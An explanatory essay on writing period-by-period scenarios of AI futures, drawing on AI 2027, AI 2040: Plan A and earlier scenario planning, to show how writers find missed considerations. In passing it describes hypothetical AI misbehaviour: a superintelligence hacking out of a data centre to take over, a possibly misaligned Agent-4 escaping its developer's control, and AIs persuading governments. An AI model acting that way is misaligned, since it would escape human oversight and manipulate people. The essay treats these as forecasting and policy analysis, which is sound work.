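# Writing scenarios of AI futures to find considerations that were missed

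## What scenario writing is and what it is meant to find

Scenario writing is a forecasting method in which someone describes, period by period, what might happen between today and some later state of the world. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) use it to think about how the world might reach superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. They publish some of the results as predictions. Several also report that, while writing, they noticed facts and possible actions they had previously overlooked.

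During the drafting of *AI 2027*, the best known of these scenarios, players in a war game proposed having highly capable AIs design reliable lie detectors for humans. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, told Jasmine Sun in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* (2025) that his team had not been thinking about them until then, and that the idea changed everything that followed in the game.

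A *scenario* is a written sequence of dated events leading from the present to some later state of the world. It is a *scenario forecast* if the writer means it as a best guess at what will happen. Kokotajlo described *AI 2027* this way in an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, saying that at each point the team wrote what it thought was the most likely continuation. "Most likely" here means the single most probable outcome, which can differ from the median. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) later added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been their single most probable year for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do as wide a range of tasks as a person), while their median estimates were somewhat later.

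A *prescriptive scenario* sets out what the writer thinks should be done and what would follow. Most of its events may still be predictions. *AI 2040: Plan A*, the prescriptive successor to *AI 2027*, stipulates that the United States makes good choices. But according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), everyone else behaves naturally, including by trying to thwart the United States where they have an incentive to.

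An *actor* is a person, company, government or AI system whose choices affect the course of events. A *subquestion* is a narrower question whose answer helps settle a larger one. For example, estimating how many computer chips a country could hide from inspectors helps settle whether a treaty limiting AI would hold. A *consideration* is a fact, mechanism or possible action that should change a forecast or a plan once someone notices it. A *find* is a consideration that the writer had not thought of, or had given little weight, before writing the scenario. Any story of the future contains details that are new to its author, but most of them are not finds because they should not change a forecast or a plan.

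### Four reasons to write one

People who run scenario forecasting workshops give four reasons for writing scenarios: to clarify the writer's views, communicate them to others, find new considerations, and put a forecast on record.

Writing a scenario can clarify the writer's own views. Someone who expects a "slow takeoff" may find that they cannot write even one plausible year of it, or that two of their beliefs do not fit into the same story. Clarifying views was the first aim listed in AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021), a small think tank's collection of short future histories. The think tank wanted to check that abstract views, above all those about extinction and how to stay safe, had plausible concrete instances. A dated story also helps communication by showing readers what the writer means by "AGI" or "the singularity", terms people use in very different ways. And once a forecast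 is on record, others can compare it with events. Kokotajlo told Sun that this puts people off, because nobody can fault you later for a prediction you never wrote down.

A scenario can be wrong as a prediction and still raise a new consideration worth thinking about, so the claim that scenarios do this needs its own evidence. In *What 2026 looks like* (2021), Kokotajlo had AI reach the level of human experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, in 2025. *Introducing AI 2027*, an otherwise admiring account on Astral Codex Ten, notes that this happened in late 2022 and that American limits on chip exports to China also came well before the date he had given. But writing the scenario year by year also led him to ask what chatbots would say about their own feelings and opinions once millions of people began asking. He guessed that companies would train them to give a dull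 party line, and that users would then demand more personality. He says he would not have thought about any of this otherwise.

Conversely, a scenario might be a perfect forecast, correct in every detail, yet teach its writer nothing new because it contains only what the writer already believed.

The claim of discovery, in this case and in most others, rests on the writer's own testimony. Kokotajlo gave this account about four years later, in an interview where he twice called his memory rusty or fuzzy, and there is no list of what he believed in early 2021 to compare it with. His report is believable because the line of thought is specific and clearly comes from the year-by-year format. But it cannot show how often the format produces such thoughts, or whether an afternoon spent on a list of questions about chatbots would have produced the same one.

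### Two kinds of find

Sometimes the writer of a scenario finds that a subquestion matters more than expected. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* gives an example from its publisher, the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*. While planning the later scenario, the project's writers wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before either country had AI that could outdo the best human programmers. When they tried to put this on a timeline, they saw that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology that lets each side verify what the other is doing, and much of that technology did not exist. So they added a crash programme to build it earlier in the story, and they changed their real policy priorities as well. Verification is a familiar issue in arms control, but the writers had underrated how much the agreement depended on when the tools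 would be ready.

Writing a scenario can also reveal an action that the writer had not considered. While working at OpenAI, Kokotajlo wrote an unpublished scenario in which one company pulls ahead and starts an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI research. When he worked through the position of its rivals, he saw that companies a few months behind would suddenly have an incentive to raise a fuss about safety and call for regulation, because they were no longer going to win. He told Sun that he would not have thought of this without gaming out how the companies would interact.

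An underrated subquestion is one the writer had already thought of but gave too little weight before writing the scenario. Nobody had thought of an unconsidered action at all, so weighing the known considerations more carefully would not have revealed it. The lie detector was an unconsidered action until someone with very capable AIs at their disposal thought of having them build one.

Both sorts of find depend on the story around them. The trailing companies have their new motive only in worlds where one company gets clearly ahead and the others know it. A find can be worth having even if the scenario as a whole is wrong, but the steps that lead to it must at least be possible, and the more likely they are, the more the find matters.

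### Scenario planning, fiction and single-question forecasts

*Scenario planning* has a different purpose from scenario writing, despite the similar name. Convergence Analysis, a research group that advocates it for AI governance, defines it as a family of methods for evaluating strategies across several plausible futures. The planner usually begins by choosing a few major uncertainties, such as how soon AGI arrives and how hard it is to make safe, and then combines their possible values. Two uncertainties with three values each give nine futures, and the planner looks for strategies that do tolerably well in all or most of them. The number of futures grows quickly as uncertainties are added. Convergence Analysis cites work by Kilian and colleagues with 14 uncertainties and 47 values in total, which yields 15,116,544 combinations. Those researchers surveyed experts and used a computer to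 reduce the combinations to four.

Governments and think tanks work with much smaller sets of scenarios. *AI Scenarios 2030*, published by the British Government Office for Science on 15 June 2026, combines six "critical uncertainties" into five narratives. It leaves out any intervention by the British government so that officials can test their own policies against each future. CFG's *The future of AI* likewise describes five futures, from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion, so that policymakers can look for policies that hold up in them.

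A planner of this kind decides at the outset which uncertainties matter. That is sensible if the aim is a robust strategy, but a factor left off the list has few chances to be noticed later, except while someone is writing out the narratives. The writer of a single scenario fixes only the present and then has to deal with whatever comes up next. The drawback is that one path shows little about how others might go. The AI Futures Project makes a similar distinction between scenario planning, which explores the space of possibilities and prepares for contingencies, and its own "scenario scrutiny", which tests and strengthens one plan by writing out a story in which a proposed policy is supposed to work.

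Scenarios are harder to distinguish from fiction. Kokotajlo recalls that at an early workshop some participants wrote dated timelines, while many others invented a character and described a day in that person's life in 2035. He thinks fiction writers mostly aim to entertain or to prove a point, while a forecaster at least tries to say what will happen. In *What 2026 looks like* he also wrote that most stories are written backwards, with the author choosing an ending and arranging events to reach it. Critics who dismiss *AI 2027* as science fiction can reply that readers can't see a writer's intentions, and that the team had the blogger Scott Alexander rewrite the text several times to make it more engaging. Dates and numbers are a firmer basis for telling forecasts from fiction, since later events can contradict them. Writing backwards hinders the search for missed considerations more than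 lively prose does, because a writer who already knows the ending has little reason to ask what an actor who might disrupt it would really do.

Probability forecasts on single questions ("Will the United States nationalise its AI companies by 2030?") express confidence as a number, and after enough questions anyone can score the forecaster. Scenarios do neither well. As the AI Futures Project concedes, it is awkward to write that something happens "with 38% probability" in the middle of a story, and a reader cannot tell from the text which steps the writer firmly believes. The whole path is also unlikely. If it has twenty steps, each with an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it, its probability is about 1 per cent. Kokotajlo calls the probability of *AI 2027* literally happening extremely small. But someone has to think of a question before anyone can forecast the answer, and writing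 a scenario is one way to find such questions.

### From Kahn and Wiener to *AI 2040*

The idea that writing out a sequence of events can reveal neglected questions long predates its use for AI. In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had worked at the RAND research institute, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which Open Philanthropy counts among the most famous products of professional futurism. In their case for scenarios, available as Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios*, they argue that analysts who reason in the abstract can avoid details and dynamics. Many sets of details are possible and none seems especially worth the trouble, so the analysts work through none of them. Kahn and Wiener thought that examining even a few arbitrarily chosen cases closely can be very helpful. They also thought that scenarios weaken "carry-over" thinking, the habit of assuming that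 the future will resemble the present, and let analysts see how military, economic, psychological and political factors interact, including the personalities of individual leaders.

Some critics said that only a paranoid mind could dream up the plots and provocations in scenarios. Kahn and Wiener replied that planners have to prepare for unpleasant events because such events happen. Another criticism was that scenarios may be so far from reality that they mislead. Kahn and Wiener replied that a scenario "is not used as a predictive device", and that any fault lies with the particular scenario and not with the method. This second reply is weaker than it looks, because it leaves the analyst without a rule for telling a valuable surprise from a silly one. Kahn and Wiener wanted scenarios to be plausible, but they also warned against keeping to the most plausible ones, since events that observers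 would have found incredible keep happening. They also admitted that scenarios may do little or nothing to help with the possibilities they leave out.

The oil company Shell made the method famous in the 1970s. Pierre Wack and Ted Newland developed it there by telling stories about how the wider business world might change, and Harvard Business Review (2013) credits them with having to some extent envisioned the decade's oil crises. Shell (2013) claims that its decision makers were mentally prepared for the oil shock because they had already imagined it, but this is the company's own account, given forty years later. In a passage quoted by the consultancy Rohrbeck Heger, Wack gave scenarios two purposes: anticipating risk and "discovering strategic options of which you were previously unaware". He thought the second was more important in the long run. He saw little value in scenarios that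 only put different numbers on an obvious uncertainty, such as oil at 20 or 40 dollars a barrel. The people at Shell did not regard their scenarios as predictions, and *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) rules out reading scenarios as projections, predictions or preferences.

Kokotajlo and his collaborators dropped that restriction. In *Vignettes workshop*, Kokotajlo (2021) invited people to an online gathering on 25 and 26 June 2021, which he organised with Katja Grace of AI Impacts after a smaller trial some months earlier. Participants were to write plausible "vignettes", short future histories of AI, criticise the implausible parts of each other's, and amend them. The workshop gave rise to Kokotajlo's best-known early scenario. The dates here come from the announcement, because Kokotajlo first told Sun that he had attended a vignettes workshop in 2019 and then doubted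 his recollection.

He posted *What 2026 looks like* on 6 August 2021, about six weeks after the workshop. It is a scenario forecast covering 2022 to 2026 year by year, and he intended to continue it until the story reached extinction, utopia or something equally final. The first reason he gave for writing it was that trying to write a concrete example sometimes teaches you things, for instance that a possibility is more or less plausible than you had thought.

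*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo published with four co-authors in April 2025, is a much larger scenario forecast. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates AI research during 2027 and sets off an intelligence explosion, and the story then splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe their task as impossible but defend attempting it, partly because painting the whole picture makes them notice questions and connections they had not considered or appreciated.

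*AI 2040: Plan A* followed on 9 July 2026, when Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its release. The AI Futures Project calls this prescriptive scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the United States and China agree to hold back an intelligence explosion, delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The 2030 date is a forecast, and the team does not fully agree on it. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he expects superintelligence before 2030 if nobody intervenes, while 2030 is the median forecast of Thomas Larsen, who led the project.

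## How to write the scenario, period by period

For *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 conditioned on it, and so on to 2026. Conditioning on a period means treating everything in it as having happened, including the guesses, and working out what would follow. A writer looking for missed considerations needs a few steps beyond this core method, because it is easy to overlook one while writing or to imagine afterwards that the scenario revealed one.

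### Before the first period

Before starting the scenario, the writer should write a page of current beliefs and not revise it afterward. The page should give a median year for superintelligence and the most likely year, along with probabilities for a handful of events, such as a treaty or the theft of a leading model. It should also name the actors who seem likely to matter, say what each wants, and rank a few subquestions by importance. Anything important in the finished scenario that is absent from this page, or ranked low on it, may be a consideration the writer had missed or underrated.

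Without such a page the writer has to rely on memory. Kokotajlo's favourite example of something his team had not been thinking about is the AI-built lie detector, yet he had published the idea himself years before the war game. *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities* (Kokotajlo, 2020) lists developments that might matter for AI strategy, and it names lie detectors both as a technology that could make commitments more credible and as one that could help groups coordinate. The war game took the idea much further. Both countries questioned their leaders every day about whether anyone was breaking the treaty, and the American president tested people for loyalty and set off a coup and a countercoup. The game may well have taught him something, but he had underrated the idea rather than missed it, and we know this only because the old list survives.

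The next step is to describe the state of the world on the first day. A few measured quantities are enough, provided that later events will change them. *AI 2027* tracks the computing power used to train the largest models, starting from about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for GPT-4. It also tracks China's share of the world's AI computing (about 12 per cent), the leading company's lead over its rivals (three to nine months), and an "AI R&D progress multiplier", which compares the speed of research on algorithms with and without AI help. A multiplier of 1.5 means that the company achieves in one week what would otherwise take a week and a half. In the story it stands at 1.5 in early 2026 and reaches 3 in January 2027. Numbers like these constrain the writer, who has to account in June for the million chips a company had in March.

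A long project may also have to revise its starting point. Kokotajlo told Jasmine Sun in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* that his team thought they would have to predict the winner of the 2024 presidential election, until they realised the election would be over before they published. In an earlier draft, California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, became law, which did not happen.

The writer then chooses between the most likely path and a path that starts from a premise. Whatever a best guess turns up probably matters in worlds we may actually get, but a best guess can miss disruptive events. Suppose that twenty such events each have an independent 5 per cent chance of happening in some period. A writer who always picks the likeliest option will leave out all twenty, although the chance that at least one happens is about 64 per cent. Starting from a premise lets the writer deliberately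 explore a world where one does. It also suits someone who wants to know what a policy would require, as in *AI 2040: Plan A*, provided that the writer fixes only the premise.

Periods should be short enough to show how the actors react to each other. Kokotajlo used whole years in 2021. *AI 2027* divides 2026 into three parts and then goes month by month through 2027, when events in the story speed up. Whole years would have been too long because the scenario assumes that rivals are three to nine months behind. One of them could catch up and the leader could respond within a single yearly entry, and the writer would never have to ask what either of them did.

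Working backward from an ending makes missed actions harder to notice, but it is useful for listing what must already be in place for that ending to happen. A plan built this way still needs a forward draft, in which the other actors can act in ways that make it fail.

### Writing each period

It helps to start each period with what the best AI systems can now do, who has access to them and what they cost. Each main actor then makes a move, and after that the public reacts. The order matters because actors can respond only to what they know about, and the writer has to decide what they know.

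In the mid-2026 entry of *AI 2027*, Chinese intelligence agencies think they can steal the leading American company's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI), but perhaps only once. They can steal the current model now, or wait for a better one and risk finding that security has improved. This choice appears because *AI 2027* gives China its own resources and its own view of what the Americans will do next. A single sentence saying that China tries to catch up would have left it out.

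Public reaction is more than decoration in a scenario, because it was the starting point for Kokotajlo's thoughts about chatbot personalities. When Sun asked him what distinguishes a good scenario, he pointed to Rudolf Laine's *A History of the Future*. For each period, it covers politics, ordinary life, the core technology and why it advances, and how well the AIs' goals match human ones.

After finishing a period, the writer asks what happens next and answers with an event. The writer will invent some of the detail. Kokotajlo said he had to make things up to reach the level of detail he wanted in his 2021 scenario, and that he kept checking whether they would really happen.

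At some point the writing will stall or turn vague, and the writer should mark where. One warning sign is a sentence in which nobody does anything, such as "tensions ease" or "safety improves". Another is a jump to an outcome without the events that led to it. Kokotajlo's team held a contest for alternative scenarios and received about 15 entries, most of them poor. In one, life went on as normal until a superintelligence suddenly hacked its way out of a data centre and took over. In another, the Pope gave a speech and the world moved to global governance. Kokotajlo allowed that either might happen, but the entries left out the steps in between, where people would have had a chance to do something else.

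Time pressure can produce the same effect. In a short writing session at a conference in late 2024, one participant wrote a scenario in which AGI arrives in 2027 but superintelligence not until 2037. He later said he added the ten-year gap as he was running out of time, partly to provoke debate. Readers objected to the gap more than to anything else in the scenario. One told him to work out the reasoning behind it, since he would either change his mind or have a new argument.

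When the writer gets stuck, a note in brackets, preferably worded as a question, is enough to mark the gap. The writer then picks an answer and continues, because researching every gap would use up the time for the later periods. Some guesses need no note. For example, *AI 2027* has Vice President Vance winning the 2028 election, and Kokotajlo told Sun that this was just the best guess and that nobody should read much into it. A name like that can stay as a placeholder unless a different winner would change what follows.

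### Going on to the end, and starting again

A scenario that stops where the forecast becomes difficult leaves out the periods in which earlier choices have their largest effects. The writer may have a company postpone its security upgrade in one period without any consequence, and see the harm from the delay only when a rival steals a far more capable model three periods later. Stopping early is still tempting. When he announced *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo admitted that he had "chickened out" of continuing his 2021 scenario past 2026.

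The later periods rest on weaker evidence. *AI 2027* says that its forecast up to the end of 2026 mostly extends existing trends, and that progress during 2027 could plausibly be about five times slower or faster than it describes. A consideration found in a later period may depend on a dozen earlier guesses, and the writer should keep a list of them.

After reaching the ending, the *AI 2027* team scrapped the whole scenario and wrote it again. People working alone are most likely to skip this step. In a first draft, the writer chooses early events before knowing which of them will matter, and later corrections tend to leave those events in place. The team also learned between drafts. Its practice scenario used a simple model of how quickly AI would speed up its own development, and later modelling helped the writers choose which milestones to include. For the second draft, the writer should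 keep the page of beliefs and the list of stalls, and put the old text away. If the two drafts differ at some step, that step was less certain than it looked the first time.

Short drafts are easier to throw away. The *AI 2027* team considered shifting the story by about a year because their median forecasts were later than 2027, but decided against it, partly because of the extra work and partly because the implications would have stayed much the same. That was reasonable for a finished public document, but someone who is still exploring should keep drafts short enough to avoid that choice. One to three pages is a sensible size for a first attempt, and the writer can then expand the periods with the most bracketed questions.

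Writers can also reuse a scenario by giving it a second ending. The *AI 2027* team wrote the first ending, in which the race continues, without aiming for any particular outcome. They then wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises, so they wrote a branch, an alternative continuation from a chosen point in the scenario. This took several attempts. Because they had a kind of ending in mind when they wrote the branch, readers have more reason to check it for convenient events.

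### From an afternoon to a year

Participants in the workshop whose organisers gave the four reasons for writing scenarios described the path from the present to superintelligence in five stages, then reviewed, discussed and revised the results in groups of three. In these groups, readers made conditional forecasts by imagining they had seen another person's scenario come true up to a given stage, then giving a new median date for superintelligence. Similar questions covered the chance of humans losing control and the chance of a good future.

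These questions can show quite precisely where people disagree. Suppose a reader's median is 2035. If it stays at 2035 after the first two stages of a colleague's scenario and falls to 2030 after the third, the reader sees something in the third stage as strong evidence, and the group can ask what it is. If nothing in the scenario changes the reader's median, the reader and the colleague may disagree about what counts as evidence.

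Nearly all of the 23 people who filled in the feedback survey said the workshop had been a good use of their time, and they generally found the writing more valuable than the discussion. This is a reason to spend most of an afternoon writing. The survey is weak evidence about whether the workshop helped people find missed considerations, because respondents had chosen to attend and nobody counted what they found. One organiser thought the workshop had mainly made people do something they had already been meaning to do.

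A student group later ran a six-hour version, with two hours of reading and discussion, then four hours alternating between silent writing and small-group discussion. The students dropped the probability questions about each other's scenarios and thought this was an improvement. They also added forecasts for seven AI benchmarks, but later thought they should have used about three or allowed much more time. Their experience suggests keeping most numbers out of the session, though each participant can fill in a page of beliefs beforehand.

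In the version Kokotajlo described to Sun, people write for three hours and spend the next hour reading each other's work. At one event, the organisers printed the scenarios and taped them to a wall, ordered from the fastest timelines to the slowest. Two people could then look for where their stories diverged. For example, both might describe the same next three years, followed by an intelligence explosion in one story and a gradual change in the economy in the other. What would lead to one outcome rather than the other is a subquestion worth writing down.

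*AI 2027* took far more work. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland spent a couple of months on it before others joined. In December 2024, the team wrote the draft that became the published version. When they reached the strangest parts of 2027, they paused for tabletop exercises, games in which people play the actors and decide their moves in turn. More than 100 people commented on the December draft, including think-tank researchers and congressional staffers, and the team spent the next couple of months on revisions and the website. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, hundreds of people reviewed the text at some point.

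In a single interview, Kokotajlo first said that five people had worked full-time for more than half a year, and later that the project had been a year's work for five full-time staff. That is between two and a half and five person-years. He roughly guesses that *What 2026 looks like* took him two months at half-time, or about one person-month. Both projects produced new ideas that he still talks about, so the extra work was evidently not needed for that. It went into research, review and a text that outsiders would read.

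Reviewers can raise questions that a writer working alone has trouble thinking of. For the 2021 vignettes workshop, Kokotajlo suggested questions such as "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" and asked how, in a story where twenty nations promise not to build a certain kind of AI, they came to make that promise. AI Impacts recommends repeating the comments and revisions until the criticisms subside. But a writer can also quiet critics by removing whatever is unusual, so it is better to keep a copy of the draft from before the comments. It is also better for people to write alone first, so that one confident participant does not set everyone's assumptions.

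Someone with little time can also start from an existing scenario. Kokotajlo encourages readers to accept most of *AI 2027*, choose the point where they disagree and write their own continuation. The AI Futures Project has offered $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. Borrowing the early periods saves the work of estimating chip supplies and training runs, but the new writer also inherits the mistakes in those periods and can find missed considerations only after the point where the two scenarios diverge.

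### Starting from parameters or from chance

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) built its five futures differently, starting with 25 parameters that could affect major decisions about AI and keeping nine. It dropped the rest because they were too far upstream, such as a global economic crisis, or too far downstream, such as job losses, which depend on how capable AI agents are. It then turned each remaining parameter into a yes-or-no question with a definition. For example, the answer for automated AI research is yes if AI agents can speed up the entire research process at least threefold.

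Nine yes-or-no questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The researchers discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. They compared answers two or three at a time so that they did not have to judge every complete combination. One rule excluded an escalating AI rivalry between the United States and China without automated AI research, because the researchers thought governments would not treat AI as such a priority without it. The four rules that CFG gives as examples would leave 210 combinations if applied strictly. The researchers grouped the combinations they kept into about ten narratives and drafted each one year by year, without assigning likelihoods. Narratives that began alike shared an opening until a distinctive event separated them.

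This method leads writers to futures that none of them would have picked as most likely, but they also discard many futures before writing them out. For example, CFG left out a world where powerful open-weight models (models that anyone can download) exist without large-scale misuse. It said it did this because misuse matters more for policy and the number of scenarios had to stay manageable, not because such a world is unlikely. These scenarios therefore can't show anything important that might happen in that world.

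Some changes came from review instead. In the first draft, the arms race led to acute conflict. Reviewers suggested that the countries might hold back and settle into a long standoff, and the researchers decided to write both endings. The project ran from August 2024 to April 2025, with a group of 20 experts from outside industry. The forecasting platform Metaculus held a related two-day workshop in which professional forecasters and subject experts used scenario planning and forecasting to evaluate policies for reducing AI risk.

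Another way to start is to generate a random future from Kokotajlo's 2020 list, using a button that he and Asya Bergal added. The user gives each possibility on the list a probability of happening before advanced AI arrives, and the button then draws which ones do. Kokotajlo called it "very crude", but many of the futures it generated looked too crazy, and he concluded from this that his probabilities were probably too high across the board. Even when each probability looks modest, many of the possibilities can happen together. If a list has forty entries at 20 per cent each, the average draw contains eight of them.

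The button draws each item independently, so it can select both rapid progress and stagnation in computing hardware. The user then has to draw again or toss a coin between the contradictory results. Kokotajlo also described a version that mostly avoids this problem. The user enters probabilities for only the next five years, records the draw, revises the probabilities in light of it and draws again for the following five years. Kokotajlo used a random number generator to decide whether AGI arrived in each year.

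This method is also written period by period, but the events are drawn at random instead of being the writer's best guesses. He thought it less biased than the usual way of imagining detailed futures. It brings in unlikely events that a best guess leaves out. The draw only provides a list of events, so the writer still has to work out who responds to them and how. The method seems most useful as a second exercise for someone whose first scenario contained no surprises.

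### A specimen

The following two periods are invented, and the first version is deliberately weak.

> *January to June 2028.* AI becomes much better at research, and progress speeds up. After a serious incident, governments grow concerned.
>
> *July to December 2028.* The United States and China agree to a pause. Tensions ease, and safety research has time to catch up.

The first draft is hard to criticise because nothing in it is absurd. But it identifies no victims of the incident and gives the governments no motives, and nothing in the first period limits what can happen in the second. The redraft starts with a few quantities and carries them forward from one period to the next.

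> *January to June 2028.* The leading company has two million AI chips. It is training its next model on 1.2 million of them and serves customers with the rest. Its current AIs double the speed of its research, and its closest rival is four months behind. In May an AI agent that manages records for 200 American hospitals locks the staff out for three days. With an election in November, the White House wants a response that voters will notice. Beijing, which is behind, offers to stop if the Americans do.
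>
> *July to December 2028.* On 1 August both governments ban training runs above a fixed size. The company halts its run the same day. It now has 1.2 million idle chips and still has to pay for them, so it... [STALL: What does it do with them? Customers may not want that much extra capacity. Could it run far more copies of its current AI as researchers? Does the ban cover that, and could an inspector tell?]

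If the company takes that option, its research on algorithms might speed up during the pause, unless the research also depends on test runs that the ban forbids. The first model it trains after the pause could then be much stronger. The weak draft didn't mention chips, so its writer could stop the training without deciding what the company would do with them.

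## How to find subquestions that matter more than expected

In the example above, the writer got stuck on what to do with 1.2 million idle chips. A longer draft may contain dozens of bracketed questions like that one, plus others the writer never noticed. Most make little difference to the ending. To find the ones that do, the writer can look for places where the draft skips over something, then change the answer to each candidate question and see whether the ending changes.

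The AI Futures Project uses scenarios to test policy proposals, a method it calls scenario scrutiny. If a proposal's supporters can't write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better, the project regards that as a serious warning. Writing one meets only a minimum requirement, like submitting a blueprint with a construction bid. Even a one-page scenario is better than none.

### Signs of a neglected subquestion

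A subquestion may matter more than expected if an event in the scenario needs something that no earlier event supplied. Writers can find such gaps by reading the draft from the last period to the first and asking what must already exist for each event to happen. For example, the plan for *AI 2040* included a pause before either country's AI could outdo the best human programmers, but the pause needed verification equipment that nothing earlier in the story had produced.

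The missing equipment is not especially exotic, but work on it has to start early. Astral Codex Ten estimates that getting it ready would take one to two years. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, put the initial hardware at single-digit billions of dollars, plus perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent on the cost of each new data centre. If the programming milestone falls in June 2029, for example, a two-year programme has to start by June 2027, quite possibly before the two governments have begun to negotiate. The writers therefore placed their crash programme earlier in the story, calling it "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" after the American programme for Covid vaccines.

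People can see that verification matters without writing a scenario. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, makes verification and chip tracking central. But a planner without a timeline could reasonably put off building verification equipment until diplomats had agreed on something to verify, and by then it would be too late.

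The published version of *AI 2040* still has gaps of this kind. Its industrial policy includes a cap on robots, with tradable permits. Regulators can cap chips because they can add up how many operations per second the chips perform, but robots have no comparable unit. In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, published the day after the scenario, AI Futures Project asks for someone to find such a unit or design a policy that doesn't need one.

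Two parts of a draft may also contradict each other. Suppose a proposal says that AI will automate office work and that governments should retrain the people who lose their jobs, as they did after earlier waves of automation. In a scenario where AI can do all knowledge work, those people might move into manual jobs, or into jobs where customers want a human. But in the same scenario, AI researchers are working on robots that could take the manual jobs. Retraining might still help for a while, but how long depends on how far robots lag behind office software and how many jobs require a person, and the proposal mentions neither.

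Another sign that a subquestion matters is that a strategy doesn't say what to do once its goal is reached. Many American strategies aim to beat China to AGI, and the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, whom the AI Futures Project quotes, asks "Then what?" He imagines that the United States shows off its AGI, Xi Jinping declares a national emergency, and China is a year away from having its own. The United States has millions of AGIs to use in that year. It could hack the Chinese programmes, ask the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and approve air strikes, sell Beijing a licence, or just enjoy a year of rapid economic growth. Gwern suspects that people who want to win the race have not decided which of these they would choose.

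Supporters of racing could answer that the leader would spend the year turning AGI into superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* compares being the only country with superintelligence to being the only one with nuclear weapons, and estimates that the intelligence explosion would take about a year. The value of winning depends on whether the leader can get from AGI to superintelligence before the rival reaches AGI. A one-year lead is enough if this takes nine months, but not if it takes three years. The value of winning also depends on whether anyone can control an AI developed so quickly. These questions come up only if the strategy continues past "win the race".

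The AI Futures Project says calls for democratic, multinational development of AGI may be "applause lights", appeals to good values with no content behind them. Someone with a concrete proposal should be able to write the scenario's first event, such as which countries sign what, and who then owns the computers.

Changing a single assumption may also reverse a scenario's ending. The AI Futures Project suggests asking what would happen if it were much harder to give AI the goals its developers intend, if the head of the leading company secretly wanted to be a dictator, or if AI progress were slow enough for China to build its own chip supply chain.

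In *AI 2040*, countries go on building data centres during the slowdown. *Executive summary*, by hardlyworking1, reports Thomas Larsen's view that this is a good idea only under three conditions: fast scaling must bring large benefits, as it does if covert projects are a serious worry; verification must work; and the two governments must be able to destroy the data centres if the deal collapses. To meet the third condition, the scenario puts China's new data centres in Canada and America's in Mongolia, where the rival could seize them and the owner would rather destroy them than let that happen. If the owner didn't destroy them, a renewed race would start with far more computing power than the old one had. Tom Davidson, who criticises this part of the plan, calls the extra computers "dry tinder". Whether building the data centres makes the world safer or more dangerous therefore depends on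 what sounds like a military detail, namely whether a government would really blow up its own data centres.

### Testing whether a step is decisive

A *decisive step* is a step in a scenario whose removal or reversal changes the outcome. To test whether a step is decisive, the writer should first choose which outcome to compare, such as who controls the first superintelligence or whether a treaty is still in force in 2040. The writer then removes or reverses the step, keeps everything before it the same, rewrites all the later periods and compares the two endings. Editing only the sentences that mention the step is not enough, because the other events already lead to the old ending.

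In the specimen, one outcome to estimate is how much progress on algorithms the leading company makes during a one-year pause. Its AIs already make its research twice as fast as it would be without AI. If running extra copies of them on the idle chips made it three times as fast, the company would make as much progress in 12 months as its staff would have made in 36 months without AI. If the ban stopped the company from using AI in research at all, including on the idle chips, it would make only 12 months' progress. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how the ban is worded and whether inspectors can enforce it.

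If the AI agent locked staff out of 200 banks instead of the hospitals, the White House would still want a response before the election, Beijing would still offer to stop, and the ban would probably come out the same. So it doesn't much matter which incident the story uses, but it needs one, because without an incident the White House may see no reason to act, and there may be no pause.

The date of an event may matter less than the event itself. In *AI 2040*, the countries in the agreement soon become confident they can prevent the theft of model weights, and start training larger models again in January 2030. The AI Futures Project says the plan doesn't depend on that date, since the countries could stay paused until they were confident. But the plan does depend somewhat on the countries eventually agreeing about whether theft is possible. If they never agree, they have to choose between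 staying paused and resuming training without knowing who might steal the results.

Finding that a step is not decisive can save a lot of argument. The *AI 2027* team debated whether AIs would become superhumanly persuasive, and weakly predicted that they would. But Astral Codex Ten says the scenario would not change much if this were impossible, because other causes lead to the same result. For example, governments would back fast automation partly because AIs had persuaded them and partly because they feared falling behind China. When two causes support the same event, removing only one may not change the ending, so the writer has to remove both before concluding that neither matters.

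A step in a scenario can be decisive without needing further research. If nearly everyone expects it to go one way, and for good reasons, learning more about it will seldom change a plan. The subquestions most worth studying are those where the answer is uncertain, the scenario's ending depends on it, and someone could find out more.

A writer can test a policy the same way, by inserting it into an existing scenario and seeing what changes. The AI Futures Project does this with AI liability, meaning laws that make developers pay for the harm their systems cause. In the *AI 2027* story, OpenBrain is using an AI, Agent-4, to make its research 50 times faster, without knowing whether Agent-4 is aligned. Its Chinese competitor, DeepCent, is two months behind. If OpenBrain continues, it may lose control of Agent-4, but if it shuts Agent-4 down, it gives up its lead. A liability law passed in 2026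 might have prevented some risky public releases before this point, but the AI Futures Project does not see how it would settle the choice OpenBrain now faces.

One reply is that they chose the wrong scenario. If the main danger is that criminals will misuse AI, the courts will still be there afterwards to make the company pay, and that prospect may make it more careful. A supporter of liability could also argue that the same prospect should influence OpenBrain before it builds Agent-4. That is reasonable, but the supporter still has to say by when OpenBrain would fear a lawsuit more than it fears DeepCent, and why. The example brings out this subquestion about timing, which a general case for liability can easily leave out.

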